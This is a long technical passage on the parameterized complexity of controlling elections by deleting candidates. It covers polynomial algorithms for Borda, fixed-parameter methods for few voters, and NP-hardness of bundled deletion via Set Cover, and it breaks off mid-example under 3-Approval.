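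In *Iterative Voting, Control and Sentiment Analysis*, Loreggia uses the same device in a related proof for Veto, where the chair replaces candidates instead of only deleting them. In that proof, the despised candidate has one veto, and pairs of voters ensure that every other candidate except the rival has at least two.

### The algorithm for Borda

Because the effects of deletions on the difference between p and d add up under Borda, the chair can do what failed under plurality, namely rank the candidates by their separate effects and delete the best ones. For each rival p, the algorithm takes the following steps:

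1. Compute the score of p minus the score of d.
2. For every other candidate c, compute the gain from deleting c, which is the number of voters who rank d, c, p in this order minus the number who rank p, c, d in this order.
3. Choose the k candidates with the largest gains, leaving out any whose gain is zero or negative.
4. Add their gains to the difference from step 1. If the result is positive, the answer is yes, and deleting these candidates stops d.

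If no rival gives a positive result, the answer is no.

An exchange argument shows that the algorithm finds a solution whenever one exists. Suppose a set of at most k deletions puts p ahead of d. If the set contains a candidate with a smaller gain than one who stays, swapping the two improves p's position, since no other gain changes. Removing a candidate with a negative gain from the set also helps. Repeating these steps leads to the set the algorithm chooses, or to one with the same total gain.

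Suppose three voters have the rankings d, a, b, p; p, d, a, b; and p, b, d, a, and the budget is k = 1. Then d and p have 6 points each, and a and b have 3 each. Sharing first place counts as winning in the nonunique-winner model, so the chair still has to stop d from winning.

| Rival | Score minus d's | Gain from each possible deletion | Best difference with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | a: 1, b: 0 | 1 |
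| a | −3 | p: 0, b: 0 | −3 |
| b | −3 | p: 0, a: 2 | −1 |

Deleting a gains the rival p one point on d, because the voter who ranks d, a, b, p places a between them and no voter ranks p above a and a above d. Deleting b gains p nothing, because b is between them in two votes, one with d above p and one with p above d. The algorithm deletes a, which leaves p with 4 points and d with 3. If the chair had deleted b instead, d and p would have tied at 4.

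The largest single gain in the table goes to a different rival, b, who gains two points on d when a is deleted. But b starts three points behind d and still loses. The algorithm therefore has to try every rival and cannot simply pick the deletion that gives any rival the largest gain on d.

With m candidates and n voters, computing the gains takes about m² · n steps, and sorting them adds little time. For 200 candidates and 1,000 voters, that is about 40 million steps, regardless of the budget.

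Russell's 2007 thesis, *Complexity of control of Borda count elections*, was apparently the first study of this topic. According to Loreggia and colleagues, it gave some results on adding and deleting voters but left the candidate questions open. They presented two workshop papers in 2014 that focused on experiments with replacing candidates, then announced the answers for Borda in a short conference paper in 2015. They found that adding, deleting and replacing candidates are all solvable in polynomial time when the chair wants to stop a candidate from winning.

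The result on deletion also follows from the one on replacement. Suppose the chair has k spare candidates whom every voter ranks at the bottom. Under Borda, adding a spare gives each original candidate one point per voter, so their score differences don't change. Replacing some candidates with spares therefore has the same effect on d as deleting them, and an algorithm for replacement can solve the deletion problem. Loreggia uses this idea in the opposite direction, to show that replacement is at least as hard as deletion for plurality and similar rules.

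Zhou and colleagues note that the strategy for stopping a candidate also works when voters rank only their top few candidates and leave the others tied at the bottom.

### Making a chosen candidate win under Borda

If the chair wants p to win, p has to match or beat every remaining candidate, not only d. For example, in an election with two voters, one ranks d, a, p, e, b and the other ranks e, b, p, d, a. Then d and e have 5 points each, p has 4, and a and b have 3 each.

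The chair can stop d from winning by deleting only a, which leaves e with 4 points and d with 3. No single deletion can make p win, even jointly. Deleting a leaves p tied with d at 3 points, behind e with 4, and deleting b leaves p tied with e at 3, behind d with 4. Deleting d or e, which is allowed when the aim is to make p win, leaves the other with 4 points and p with 3. The chair needs to delete both a and b, after which p, d and e tie at 2.

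In larger elections, each deletion has a separate gain for every opponent, so the chair can no longer sort deletions by a single number and must find at most k deletions whose gains close all the gaps at once. Deciding whether such deletions exist is NP-hard, and Chen and colleagues proved that it remains NP-hard even with only ten voters.

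## Deleting candidates one at a time with few voters

The plurality election built from Hitting Set needs a separate ranking for every set and every element. Three voters have only three rankings, too few to encode an arbitrary list of sets when each deletion removes a single candidate. The algorithms by Chen and colleagues for t-Approval and t-Veto use this limit, while the algorithm for Borda runs in polynomial time anyway.

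With m candidates, the chair has up to 2ᵐ⁻¹ sets of deletions to consider. He can instead start by choosing which of the n voters should end up giving p a point. There are only 2ⁿ such choices, or eight for three voters. He then has to find deletions that produce the chosen outcome.

### Plurality and Veto

Under plurality, the choice of voters settles the deletions, because everyone whom a chosen voter ranks above p has to go, and nobody else. For each rival p, the algorithm takes these steps:

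1. Choose a set of voters, all of whom prefer p to d.
2. Delete every candidate whom at least one of the chosen voters ranks above p.
3. Recount. If this took at most k deletions and p has more points than d, the answer is yes.

The algorithm tries every such set of voters for every rival, and if none of them works, the answer is no.

The algorithm finds a solution whenever one exists. Suppose the chair has a plan that puts p ahead of d by deleting at most k candidates, and consider the voters who rank p first after these deletions. The plan must delete everyone those voters originally ranked above p. When the algorithm reaches this set of voters, it deletes only candidates in the plan, and perhaps not all of them. The chosen voters still give their points to p, and d scores no higher than under the plan, because putting a candidate back on the ballot never gives anyone else a point, so p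 is still ahead.

Suppose three voters rank five candidates as follows:

- voter 1: d, a, b, c, e
- voter 2: a, c, e, d, b
- voter 3: b, c, e, d, a

Candidates d, a and b have one point each, so d shares first place and the chair still has to stop him. The algorithm tries these combinations, apart from the empty set of voters, which leads to no deletions:

| Rival | Chosen voters | Deletions | Rival's points | Points of d |
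|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | none | 1 | 1 |
| b | 3 | none | 1 | 1 |
| c | 2 | a | 1 | 1 |
| c | 3 | b | 1 | 1 |
| c | 2 and 3 | a, b | 2 | 1 |
| e | 2 | a, c | 1 | 1 |
| e | 3 | b, c | 1 | 1 |
| e | 2 and 3 | a, b, c | 2 | 1 |

With a budget of 2, the chair can delete a and b, after which c beats d by two points to one. A budget of 1 is not enough. Candidate e could also beat d, but only after three deletions.

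There are m − 1 rivals and at most 2ⁿ sets of voters, and each combination takes about m · n steps to check, so the running time is O(m² · n · 2ⁿ). A hiring committee of five with 200 applicants needs about 6.4 million steps. A dozen friends choosing among 200 destinations need about two billion, which takes about two seconds at a billion steps per second. At the same speed, 40 voters with 200 candidates would need about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ steps, or more than 50 years.

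Veto works the same way from the bottom of the ballot. The chair chooses the voters who should end up vetoing d and deletes everyone they rank below d. Chen and colleagues fix the rival p first and choose only among voters who prefer p to d, so p is never deleted. However, for a given choice of voters, the deletions are the same for every rival, so a single recount can compare d with everyone who remains. This achieves the bound they state, O(m · n · 2ⁿ), which is a factor of m smaller than the bound for plurality.

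In the three-voter election, d starts with no vetoes under Veto, because the voters veto e, b and a. If the chair chooses voter 2, he needs to delete only b. Voter 2's veto then moves to d, while c still has none, so d loses.

### Sorting candidates by signature

If t is at least 2, choosing which voters should give p a point no longer determines which candidates to delete. Suppose a voter ranks five candidates above p under 2-Approval. She gives p a point once the chair has deleted any four of them, and his choice of which one to keep may affect the other votes. He may also need to keep one of the five so that d does not get a point too.

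The chair could try every group of t top candidates for every voter, as Chen and colleagues do for the problem of making a chosen candidate win. This takes about m^(tn) attempts, or 6.4 × 10¹³ for 200 candidates, three voters and t = 2. Since the exponent grows with n, this shows only that the problem is in XP.

To reach fixed-parameter tractability, Chen and colleagues sort the candidates by what they call signatures. Fix d and a rival p. The signature of any other candidate c is a list of n numbers, one for each voter:

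- 3 if she ranks c above both p and d,
- 2 if she ranks c between them,
- 1 if she ranks c below both.

Two candidates with the same signature are interchangeable for the chair's purpose. In every vote, deleting either one leaves the same number of candidates above both p and d and the same number between them, and the points of p and d depend only on these numbers.

Since each of the n entries has three possible values, there are at most 3ⁿ signatures. With three voters, there are at most 27, however many candidates there are. The chair only has to decide how many candidates with each signature to delete, rather than decide about each candidate separately.

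One example under 2-Approval has 62 candidates: d, p, 40 of type a, and 10 each of types b and c. All voters rank the candidates within a type in the same order.

- voter 1: d, all a, all b, all c, p
- voter 2: all b, p, d, all a, all c
- voter 3: all c, p, d, all a, all b

Six candidates, including d, have one point each, and p has none. There are only three signatures:

| Type | Signature | Number of candidates |
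|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1, 1) | 40 |
| b | (2, 3, 1) | 10 |
| c | (2, 1, 3) | 10 |

To put p ahead, the chair has to delete nine of the b candidates and nine of the c candidates. Voters 2 and 3 then each give a point to p and to the one remaining candidate they rank above p, and p leads d by 2 to 1. If the chair also deletes the tenth b, voter 2 gives a point to d too, and p and d tie. There are about 9 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose 18 of the 60 candidates other than p and d, and only 100 of them work. In terms of signatures, all 100 are the same solution, which deletes no candidates of type a, nine of type b and nine of type c.

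The example also shows why Chen and colleagues could not simply reuse their method for adding candidates. Adding t candidates with the same signature has the same effect on the contest between p and d as adding more of them, so the chair can ignore the rest. The number of necessary deletions has no such limit. If the example had 1,000 candidates each of types b and c, and enough of type a, the chair would have to delete 1,998 candidates, even though there would still be only three voters.

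### The integer program

Chen and colleagues find the number of deletions for each signature by solving an integer program, a list of linear inequalities whose variables must be whole numbers. Before solving it, their algorithm fixes a target outcome for each voter. For every rival p, it tries all ways of assigning one of four outcomes to each voter: only d gets a point, only p does, both do, or neither does. With n voters, this gives 4ⁿ combinations for each p.

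The algorithm can discard many of these combinations immediately. If a voter gives a point to only one of p and d, it must be the one they prefer, which leaves three possible outcomes per voter. The algorithm also skips every combination in which p would not finish ahead of d, so "only p" must occur more often than "only d". In the 62-candidate example, 11 of the 64 combinations remain for the rival p.

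For each remaining combination, the integer program has one variable x for every signature, the number of candidates with that signature to delete. The number z of candidates who have the signature is a known constant. So z − x of them stay. Adding up z − x over all signatures with a 3 in a voter's place gives u, the number of remaining candidates she ranks above both p and d. Adding it up over the signatures with a 2 in her place gives w, the number between them. The constraints are then:

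- Each x is at least 0 and at most z, since the chair cannot delete more candidates than there are.
- All the x together add up to at most k.
- In every vote, u and w meet the threshold condition of t-Approval for the chosen outcome. If only the candidate the voter prefers is to get a point, for example, then u ≤ t − 1 and u + w ≥ t − 1.

If the program has a solution, the chair can delete any candidates of each signature, in the numbers the solution gives. Conversely, if a successful set of deletions exists, counting its members by signature gives a solution to the program for the right rival and outcomes. The algorithm therefore answers correctly.

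In the example, suppose the budget is 18 and the outcomes are "only d" for voter 1 and "only p" for voters 2 and 3. For voter 2, u is 10 − x(b) and w is 0. The two inequalities are 10 − x(b) ≤ 1 and 10 − x(b) ≥ 1, so x(b) must be 9. Similarly, x(c) must be 9 for voter 3. These deletions use up the budget, so x(a) is 0. Voter 1 ranks nobody above d and still has 42 candidates between d and p, which satisfies her inequalities.

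For t-Veto, the algorithm reverses every ranking and counts vetoes instead of points. The despised candidate d must then end with more vetoes than p, so the outcome "only d" must occur more often than "only p".

### What the running time means

Hendrik Lenstra proved in 1983 that integer programs with a fixed number of variables are solvable in polynomial time. Here the number of variables is at most 3ⁿ, which depends only on the number of voters, so fixed-parameter tractability follows. Chen and colleagues state the running time as O*(m · 4ⁿ · (3ⁿ)^(3ⁿ)), where the star means that they leave out polynomial factors. The factor m counts the rivals and 4ⁿ the combinations of outcomes. The last factor is the cost of solving one integer program, and it grows extremely fast:

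| Voters | Signatures | Last factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 27 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.9 × 10⁸ |
| 3 | 27 | 4.4 × 10³⁸ |
| 4 | 81 | 3.9 × 10¹⁵⁴ |

For three voters, a computer that performs a billion steps per second would need about 10²² years to run the number of steps in the theorem's bound. Under 2-Approval, trying every pair of top candidates for each of the three voters has a smaller worst-case bound unless there are several million candidates. The theorem establishes the problem's complexity class, but its bound is too large to be useful in practice.

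The true guarantee is even weaker, because the bound leaves out a constant in the exponent. *The Subspace Flatness Conjecture and Faster Integer Programming* (Reis and Rothvoss, 2023) lists the successive bounds for N variables. Ravi Kannan's 1987 bound, which Chen and colleagues cite, contains N to the power 2.5N, which is about 4 × 10⁹⁶ for N = 27. Reis and Rothvoss reduced the running time to (log 2N) to the power O(N), but with N = 3ⁿ the exponent still grows exponentially in the number of voters.

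The algorithm in *Proximity results and faster algorithms for Integer Programming using the Steinitz Lemma* (Eisenbrand and Weismantel, 2017) avoids this double exponential. Its running time depends mainly on the number of constraints, not counting bounds on single variables. The chair's program has at most two such constraints per voter if one minimizes the number of deletions and compares the result with k afterwards. All its coefficients are 0, 1 or −1. The time for one program is then n to the power O(n²), up to polynomial factors and a factor of 3ⁿ. For ten voters, this replaces a number with more than 280,000 digits with one of about 574 digits, ignoring hidden constants. For three voters there is no gain, since 6⁴⁹ is also about 10³⁸.

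These are worst-case bounds, and a solver may do far better in practice. With three voters and 200 candidates, the algorithm has to solve at most 5,373 integer programs with no more than 27 variables each, which is small for ordinary solvers. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2014) describe a similar case in *Parameterized Algorithmics for Computational Social Choice*. For combining several rankings into one by Kemeny's method, an integer program solves practical instances much faster than a direct algorithm with a far better theoretical bound.

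### Doing without integer programming

Bredereck and colleagues nevertheless regard results that rest on Lenstra's theorem as "basically for classification". They add that direct algorithms would reveal more about the structure of a problem, and they made finding such replacements the first of nine challenges for the field. Chen and colleagues likewise ask whether there is a fixed-parameter algorithm for single deletion under t-Approval and t-Veto that avoids integer programming.

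Work on the general challenge has concentrated on elections with few candidates. *Voting and Bribing in Single-Exponential Time* (Knop, Koutecký and Mnich, 2018) replaced Lenstra's method for a large family of problems about bribing, adding and deleting voters by using integer programs with a special block structure. For many rules, this reduced the dependence on the number of candidates from double-exponential to single-exponential. The paper's results do not cover deleting candidates with few voters, and nobody appears to have published an answer to the question about single deletion since 2017.

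For a fixed t, though, a short argument shows that the answer is yes. Chen and colleagues use a table to solve the problem of adding candidates, and they count only up to t because larger numbers make no difference. The same method works for deletion if one counts the candidates who remain instead of those deleted.

The algorithm fixes a rival p and goes through the other candidates one at a time, keeping or deleting each. For each voter, it records u, capped at t, and u + w, capped at t − 1. These values determine whether the voter gives a point to p, d, both or neither. For each combination of records across the voters, a table stores the smallest number of deletions that produces it. Deleting the next candidate adds one to that number, and keeping him updates the records according to his signature. After processing all the candidates, the algorithm looks for an entry of at most k in which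 p is ahead of d.

A voter's record can take t(t + 1)/2 + 1 different values, which is 2 for plurality, 4 for 2-Approval and 7 for 3-Approval. The procedure takes about m² · n · (t(t + 1)/2 + 1)ⁿ steps. For 200 candidates and three voters under 2-Approval, this is about 7.7 million steps, which a computer can do in less than a second. Under plurality, the number of steps is m² · n · 2ⁿ, the same as for the algorithm that chooses the voters first. As before, reversing the rankings extends the result to t-Veto.

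The integer program is still useful when t grows with the number of candidates, for instance when every voter approves half of them. The table's size then grows roughly as t²ⁿ, so the table method is only in XP. The number of variables in the integer program stays at 3ⁿ, because t appears only as a constant in the inequalities.

### Many voters with few different rankings

All these algorithms also work for large electorates in which many voters submit the same ranking. Every deletion affects these voters' ballots in the same way, so the chair can treat them as one voter whose points count several times. The 43-voter election built from Hitting Set contains only seven different rankings, four of which place p above d. The plurality algorithm therefore has to try only 2⁴ = 16 sets of rankings, instead of 2¹⁹ sets of voters who prefer p to d. This does not contradict the hardness proof, because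 an instance with r elements and q sets produces r + q + 2 different rankings, which grows with the instance.

*Necessary President in Elections with Parties* (Cechlárová and Schlotter, 2026) studies a related problem in which each party must nominate exactly one of its possible candidates. The question is whether the other parties can choose their nominees so that a given candidate loses. Under t-Approval and t-Veto, this is NP-complete even if no party has more than two possible candidates, but it is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of different rankings. Under Borda, it can be solved in polynomial time. These three results match those for single deletion, although here the parties replace candidates rather than reduce their number.

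*On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2023) listed the corresponding question for committee elections as an open problem. In the elections it studies, voters may approve any number of candidates. The question is whether the problems of adding and deleting candidates that the paper proves hard also have fixed-parameter algorithms when parameterized by the number of votes.

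## Deleting candidates in bundles and the Set Cover construction

The algorithms for few voters rely on the chair being able to delete exactly the candidates he wants to remove. In bundled deletion he often cannot, because each deletion removes a fixed group that may not match those candidates. He then has to find a few groups that together remove the right candidates, and this search makes the problem hard.

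### The bundling function

Chen and colleagues describe the groups with a bundling function κ, which assigns to each candidate c a set κ(c) of candidates, called the bundle of c. It works as follows:

- Every candidate belongs to his own bundle. Single deletion is the case in which nobody else does.
- Deleting c removes everyone in κ(c) and uses up one deletion.
- Bundles may overlap.
- The effect does not spread. If κ(a) = {a, b} and κ(b) = {b, e}, then deleting a removes a and b but leaves e on the ballot.
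- The chair may not delete a candidate whose bundle contains d.

The input lists every bundle in full. The question is whether the chair can choose at most k candidates so that d is not a winner after all their bundles are deleted.

Chen and colleagues suggest thinking of a bundle as a single reason for removing someone, such as a job applicant having too few journal papers. With m candidates there are at most m such reasons. A real committee could have many more, but the problem is hard even in this simple model.

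The chair's problem would be easy, though, if bundles depended only on publication counts. Each bundle would contain the applicants with at most a certain number of papers, so one of any two bundles would contain the other. The chair would never need to delete more than one bundle and could test them one by one. With two criteria, such as papers and teaching experience, he would need at most one bundle for each, which leaves about m² pairs to test. For any fixed number of criteria, the number of combinations is still polynomial. The hardness proofs require overlapping bundles and many unrelated criteria. The model allows that many criteria because each candidate's bundle can depend on a different one.

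Bundles first appeared in research on adding voters. *Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections* (Bulteau, Chen and colleagues, 2014; journal version 2015) considers a campaign manager who wins over whole groups at once, for example with a television advertisement or by persuading someone who then brings her friends. The idea comes from combinatorial auctions, in which people bid on sets of items instead of single ones. Bundles can overlap, so adding two bundles of two voters each can bring in four, three or two voters, as *On the Computational Complexity of Variants of Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections* (Kellerhals, Korenwein and colleagues, 2017) illustrates. That paper extends the model to deleting voters and to preventing a candidate from winning, and finds that these versions are also NP-hard under plurality.

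### Set Cover and the running example

The hardness proofs for bundled deletion all start from Set Cover:

- Given: elements x₁, x₂, …, a list of sets S₁, S₂, … of these elements, and a number h.
- Question: are there at most h sets that together contain every element?

Such a selection is a cover. MathWorld's *Set Cover Problem* credits Karp's 1972 paper with the proof that the problem is NP-complete.

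One small instance will serve for all the proofs that follow. It has four elements, the sets S₁ = {x₁, x₂}, S₂ = {x₃, x₄}, S₃ = {x₂, x₃} and S₄ = {x₄}, and h = 2. No single set contains all four elements, and only one of the six pairs does:

| Sets chosen | Elements missing |
|---|---|
| S₁ and S₂ | none |
| S₁ and S₃ | x₄ |
| S₁ and S₄ | x₃ |
| S₂ and S₃ | x₁ |
| S₂ and S₄ | x₁, x₂ |
| S₃ and S₄ | x₁ |

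### Turning sets into bundles

Chen and colleagues translate a Set Cover instance into an election by introducing an element candidate xᵢ for each element and a set candidate sⱼ for each set. The bundle of a set candidate consists of himself and the element candidates of his set. Everyone else has a bundle of one. In the example, the bundles are:

| Candidate deleted | Candidates who disappear |
|---|---|
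| s₁ | s₁, x₁, x₂ |
| s₂ | s₂, x₃, x₄ |
| s₃ | s₃, x₂, x₃ |
| s₄ | s₄, x₄ |
| any other candidate | only that candidate |

The election also contains the rival p and, in some proofs, a few dummy candidates. If the aim is to stop the despised candidate d from winning, the election contains d as well. The budget k equals h, which is 2 here, so the chair may delete two candidates.

The votes differ by rule, but Chen and colleagues always arrange them so that d remains a winner while any element candidate is left, and p overtakes him once all of them are gone. The chair therefore has to remove x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ with two deletions. Deleting them one by one would take four, so he has to use the set candidates.

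If a cover of at most h sets exists, the chair deletes the corresponding set candidates. Together, their bundles contain every element candidate, so d loses. In the example, the chair deletes s₁ and s₂.

For the other direction, suppose the chair has stopped d from winning with at most h deletions. He may have deleted some element candidates directly, and these do not correspond to any set. The chair can replace each direct deletion of an element candidate xᵢ with the deletion of a set candidate sⱼ whose set contains xᵢ. Then xᵢ still disappears, and the number of deletions does not go up. After all such replacements he deletes only set candidates, and since every element candidate has disappeared, the corresponding sets form a cover of size at most h.

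With h = 3, for example, the chair could succeed by deleting s₁, s₃ and x₄. Replacing x₄ with either s₄ or s₂ gives a cover, namely S₁, S₃, S₄ or S₁, S₂, S₃ respectively.

The replacement is safe only if the additional deletions do no harm. The other element candidates in the bundle of sⱼ must be deleted anyway. The set candidate sⱼ is deleted too, so the votes must place him where his absence does not help d against p. If deleting a dummy candidate could ever help the chair, the proof must also show that deleting a set candidate would have been at least as useful.

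The argument also relies on the unstated assumption that every element lies in at least one set. Suppose the example had a fifth element that belonged to none of the sets, and h = 3. There would be no cover, but the chair could succeed by deleting s₁, s₂ and the fifth element candidate. The translation would then turn a no-instance into a yes-instance. To repair this, one can check before building the election whether any element is missing from all the sets and, if so, output a fixed election in which the chair cannot succeed.

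### Making p win with a single voter

The pattern is easiest to see in the constructive problem, where the chair wants p to win. Chen and colleagues prove that this problem, with bundled deletion, is NP-hard even with only one voter under every rule that satisfies the unanimity principle. Under this principle, a candidate whom all voters rank first must be the only winner. Plurality, Borda, Copeland's rule and maximin all satisfy it. Copeland's rule counts a candidate's wins in head-to-head contests, and maximin scores each candidate by their worst head-to-head result.

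The single voter ranks all the element candidates first, then p, then all the set candidates. In the example, her ranking is

x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, p, s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄.

With one voter, the candidate at the top of her ranking is the only winner. So p wins exactly when the chair has deleted all four element candidates and kept p. If he deletes s₁ and s₂, the ranking becomes p, s₃, s₄, and p wins. If he deletes s₁ and s₃ instead, x₄ remains and wins.

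A cover of at most h sets gives a successful plan. Conversely, any successful plan removes all the element candidates, and the exchange argument turns it into one that deletes only set candidates. The exchange is safe because the set candidates rank below p, so deleting or keeping them never affects who ranks first. The chair can therefore make p win with h deletions exactly when a cover of at most h sets exists.

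The same ranking shows how bundles make the problem harder. If each deletion removed just one candidate, the chair would only need to compare the number of candidates ahead of p with his budget. Here four candidates are ahead of p and the budget is two, so he could not succeed. With bundles, he has to find out whether two deletions can remove all four.

The unanimity principle fails under t-Veto, and under t-Approval with t ≥ 2, because several candidates can tie for first place even with only one voter. Chen and colleagues adapt the construction to these rules by adding candidates, and show that making p win is still NP-hard with one voter.

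The one-voter proof does not carry over to preventing d from winning under a rule that satisfies unanimity. If the only voter ranks d first, d wins whichever other candidates the chair deletes; otherwise, d has already lost. The chair's problem is therefore trivial, with or without bundles. For Borda and plurality, a hardness proof for this problem needs at least two voters with different preferences.

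### Why so few voters are enough

The vote in the one-voter election does not depend on the sets. There are 50,625 ways to list four sets that together cover four elements, and the translation turns each list into an election with the same nine candidates and the same single ranking but different bundles.

The plurality election built from Hitting Set, by contrast, has to encode the sets in its votes, so it needs 3,689 voters for 100 elements and 50 sets. The election built from a Set Cover instance of that size needs only one voter and 151 candidates.

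A few votes can sometimes encode a hard problem without bundles, but only if the problem has a suitable structure. For example, the ten-voter proof by Chen and colleagues for making p win under Borda with single deletion starts from the problem of choosing a few vertices of a graph so that every edge has a chosen endpoint. The proof uses only graphs in which each vertex has exactly three edges. The edges of such a graph can always be divided into four groups so that no two edges in a group share a vertex. Eight votes, two per group, encode which vertices belong to which edges, and two more adjust the scores. Set Cover has no comparable restriction, since its sets can be large and overlap in any way, but bundles can represent them directly.

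Bulteau and colleagues had used the same idea with the roles of voters and candidates exchanged. Their election has two candidates, p and g, and the campaign manager may add h voters with their bundles. Each set has a voter who supports g, and her bundle contains one supporter of p for every element of the set. If there are r elements, g starts with r − h votes and p with none. In the running example, g starts with two votes. Adding the voters for S₁ and S₂ gives g two more votes and p four, so they tie at four, which is enough for p in this problem. With any other pair of sets, p gets at most three votes and loses.

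The construction must also ensure that the manager gains nothing by adding supporters of p directly. The exchange argument does not work here, because replacing a supporter of p with a set voter gives g another vote. Bulteau and colleagues therefore put two supporters of g into the bundle of each supporter of p. When a supporter of p is added as part of a set voter's bundle, these two are not added with her, because the effect of a deletion or addition does not spread from one bundle to the next.

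Other ways of grouping candidates can also make election problems hard with very few voters. *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* (Schlotter and Cechlárová, 2025) returns to elections with one nominee per party and studies whether some choice of nominees makes a given party win. Under Copeland's rule, this problem is NP-complete with two voters, even if no party has more than two potential nominees, unless the rule counts a head-to-head tie as a full win for both candidates. In that case, the problem is solvable in polynomial time with two voters but NP-complete with three.

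### Why choosing the voters first no longer works

With single deletion under plurality, choosing which voters should give p a point determines which candidates to delete. With bundles, the chair must still find the fewest bundles that together contain all of these candidates, which is again Set Cover. The one-voter election has only one useful choice of voters, and after making it the chair still has the whole Set Cover problem to solve.

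Bundles can also remove candidates whom the chair would rather keep. Suppose four voters have these rankings under plurality:

- voter 1: d, p, a, b
- voter 2: a, p, d, b
- voter 3: p, d, a, b
- voter 4: b, d, p, a

All four candidates have one point. With single deletion, the chair deletes a, and p beats d by two points to one. If a's bundle also contains b, deleting a moves voter 4's point from b to d, and d ties with p at two points each. No other deletions prevent d from winning, whatever the budget. The single-deletion algorithm avoids this problem by removing only candidates who keep p from gaining points, but here the chair cannot remove a without b.

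Sorting candidates by signature fails for a similar reason. In the one-voter election, all four set candidates rank behind p and would count as interchangeable, yet only one of the six pairs gives a successful plan. One could also require interchangeable candidates to have bundles with the same effect, but then there might be as many types as sets, even with few voters.

A small budget helps more than a small number of voters. If k is fixed, trying every selection of at most k candidates takes about mᵏ attempts, which is polynomial but soon becomes impractical as k grows. A much better method is unlikely to exist. As Bulteau and colleagues note, Set Cover is W[2]-complete when h is the parameter, so under a standard assumption of parameterized complexity it has no fixed-parameter algorithm for h. Because the one-voter translation sets k = h, making p win by bundled deletion has no such algorithm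 for k under the same assumption, even with only one voter.

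## t-Veto with one voter, t-Approval with two, plurality with three

With the sets encoded in the bundles, Chen and colleagues' hardness proof needs only one voter under t-Veto, two under t-Approval for t of at least 2, and three under plurality. In the four-element example, the chair can again make two deletions, and only S₁ and S₂ form a cover.

### One voter under t-Veto

The only voter ranks the candidates in this order, from best to worst:

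set candidates, d, element candidates, t − 1 dummies

With one voter, every candidate has either one veto or none. For d to lose, the voter must veto him and leave at least one other candidate without a veto. She vetoes d exactly when at most t − 1 candidates remain below him. If there are r elements, r + t − 1 candidates start out below d, so the chair must remove at least r of them.

Under Veto, where t = 1, there are no dummies, and the voter in the example ranks s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄, d, x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄.

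| Deleted | Remaining ranking | Vetoed | Result for d |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄, d, x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | x₄ | ties for first place |
| s₁ and s₂ | s₃, s₄, d | d | loses |
| s₁ and s₃ | s₂, s₄, d, x₄ | x₄ | ties for first place |
| s₂ and s₃ | s₁, s₄, d, x₁ | x₁ | ties for first place |

The chair can choose among 28 pairs of candidates, and only s₁ and s₂ works.

In general, if there is a cover of at most h sets, the chair deletes the corresponding set candidates, which also removes every element candidate. Only the t − 1 dummies remain below d, so the voter vetoes them and d. Any remaining set candidate has no veto and beats d.

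This last step requires a surviving set candidate, so Chen and colleagues assume that h is smaller than the number of sets. Without this assumption the translation can fail. Suppose the example contained only S₁ and S₂, again with h = 2. These two sets form a cover, but deleting s₁ and s₂ would leave d alone on the ballot, and he would win. No other two deletions would remove all four elements, so the chair could not succeed. The excluded instances are easy to solve, because when h is at least the number of sets, one can choose them all and check whether they contain every element.

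For the converse, suppose the chair has stopped d with at most h deletions, which may include dummies and element candidates as well as set candidates. At most t − 1 candidates remain below d, and there were originally t − 1 dummies, so the number of elements still on the ballot is at most the number of deleted dummies. For each remaining element, we can therefore replace the deletion of a dummy with the deletion of a set candidate whose set contains that element, and drop any dummy deletions left over. Replacing each direct deletion of an element candidate in the same way leaves at most h deleted set candidates, and their sets form a cover.

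The example shows such a replacement under 2-Veto when the chair can delete three candidates. The ranking now has one dummy, g, at the bottom. If the chair deletes s₁, s₃ and g, the remaining ranking is s₂, s₄, d, x₄. The voter vetoes d and x₄, so d loses even though x₄ remains. Replacing g with s₄ in the set of deleted candidates gives the cover S₁, S₃, S₄.

Deleting a dummy therefore helps the chair exactly as much as deleting one element candidate directly, since both use one deletion and remove one candidate from below d. Deleting a set candidate whose set contains a remaining element also uses one deletion and removes at least one candidate from below d, so the chair never needs to delete dummies.

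With single deletion, the chair would only have to compare r with his budget, as he does in the one-voter election when he wants p to win, and check that enough candidates remain above d.

### Two voters under t-Approval

The one-voter construction relies on giving d a veto he did not have before. Under t-Approval, deletions never take a point away from d, so another candidate has to overtake him. Chen and colleagues use a rival p and two groups of dummies, G with t − 2 members and F with t − 1. The two voters rank the candidates as follows:

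- voter 1: d, element candidates, G, p, set candidates, F
- voter 2: p, F, d, element candidates, set candidates, G

Voter 1 always gives d a point. Voter 2 gives one point each to p and the t − 1 members of F, and ranks d next. So d, p and every member of F start with one point each.

If the chair deletes p or any member of F, d moves into voter 2's top t and gets a second point. With two voters, no candidate can have more than two points, so d is a winner. A successful plan must therefore keep p and all of F on the ballot. As long as they stay, d has exactly one point, and voter 2's points all go to p and F.

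To beat d, a candidate needs a point from each voter. Only p and the members of F get one from voter 2. Voter 1 ranks every member of F below p, so if she gives any of them a point, she also gives one to p. The chair can therefore prevent d from winning exactly when he can get p into voter 1's top t without deleting p or any member of F.

Under 2-Approval, G is empty and F has one member, f. In the example, the votes are:

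- voter 1: d, x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, p, s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄, f
- voter 2: p, f, d, x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄

| Deleted | Points from voter 1 | Points from voter 2 | Points of d | Highest other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | d, x₁ | p, f | 1 | 1 |
| s₁ and s₂ | d, p | p, f | 1 | 2 |
| s₁ and s₃ | d, x₄ | p, f | 1 | 1 |
| s₁ and f | d, x₃ | p, d | 2 | 1 |
| s₁ and p | d, x₃ | f, d | 2 | 1 |

Again only one pair works, this time out of 45.

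For any t of at least 2, a cover of at most h sets gives a successful plan. Once the chair has deleted the corresponding set candidates, voter 1's top t candidates are d, the t − 2 members of G and p, so p gets his second point. No set candidate needs to survive here, because p is the one who beats d, and the proof works for every h.

### The dummies between d and p

The published proof of the converse needs more care. Chen and colleagues state that p can get voter 1's point if and only if the chair deletes all the element candidates. This is true for t = 2, but for larger t the chair can also delete members of G.

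Under 3-Approval, G has one member, g, and F has two. Voter 1 ranks

d, x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, g, p, s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄, f₁, f₂.

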